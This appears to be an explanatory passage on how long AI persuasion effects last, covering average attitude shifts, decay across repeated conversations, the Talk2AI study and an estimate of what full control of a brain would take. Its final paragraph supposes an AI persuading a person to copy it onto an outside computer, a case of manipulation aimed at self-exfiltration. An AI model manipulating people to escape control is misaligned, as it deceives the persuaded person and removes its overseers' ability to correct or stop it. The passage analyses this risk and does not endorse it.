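An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale gives almost no information about how any one of those 2,782 people will act on a particular day. None of these studies tried to make a chosen person do a chosen thing months later, so they don't show whether that kind of control is possible.

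An AI that talked to someone regularly might influence them more than one that talked to them once. If 40% of an effect survives each month and each monthly conversation adds the same amount, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. Nobody knows whether real effects add up like this. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying the question, from 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with an AI over four weeks.

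Even regular contact with a person wouldn't give an AI complete control of them. AI Impacts thinks complete control of a brain would take corrections more than once a second, some at precise microscopic locations inside it. Keeping someone broadly sympathetic to a cause is a much less precise goal. One LessWrong reader found the need for repeated contact mildly reassuring, because it meant a nature retreat might clear someone's mind of an AI's influence.

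Persuasion that lasts only an hour can have permanent results if the person acts on it in that time. If an AI persuades someone to copy it onto an outside computer, that person's regret the next week won't undo the copying.
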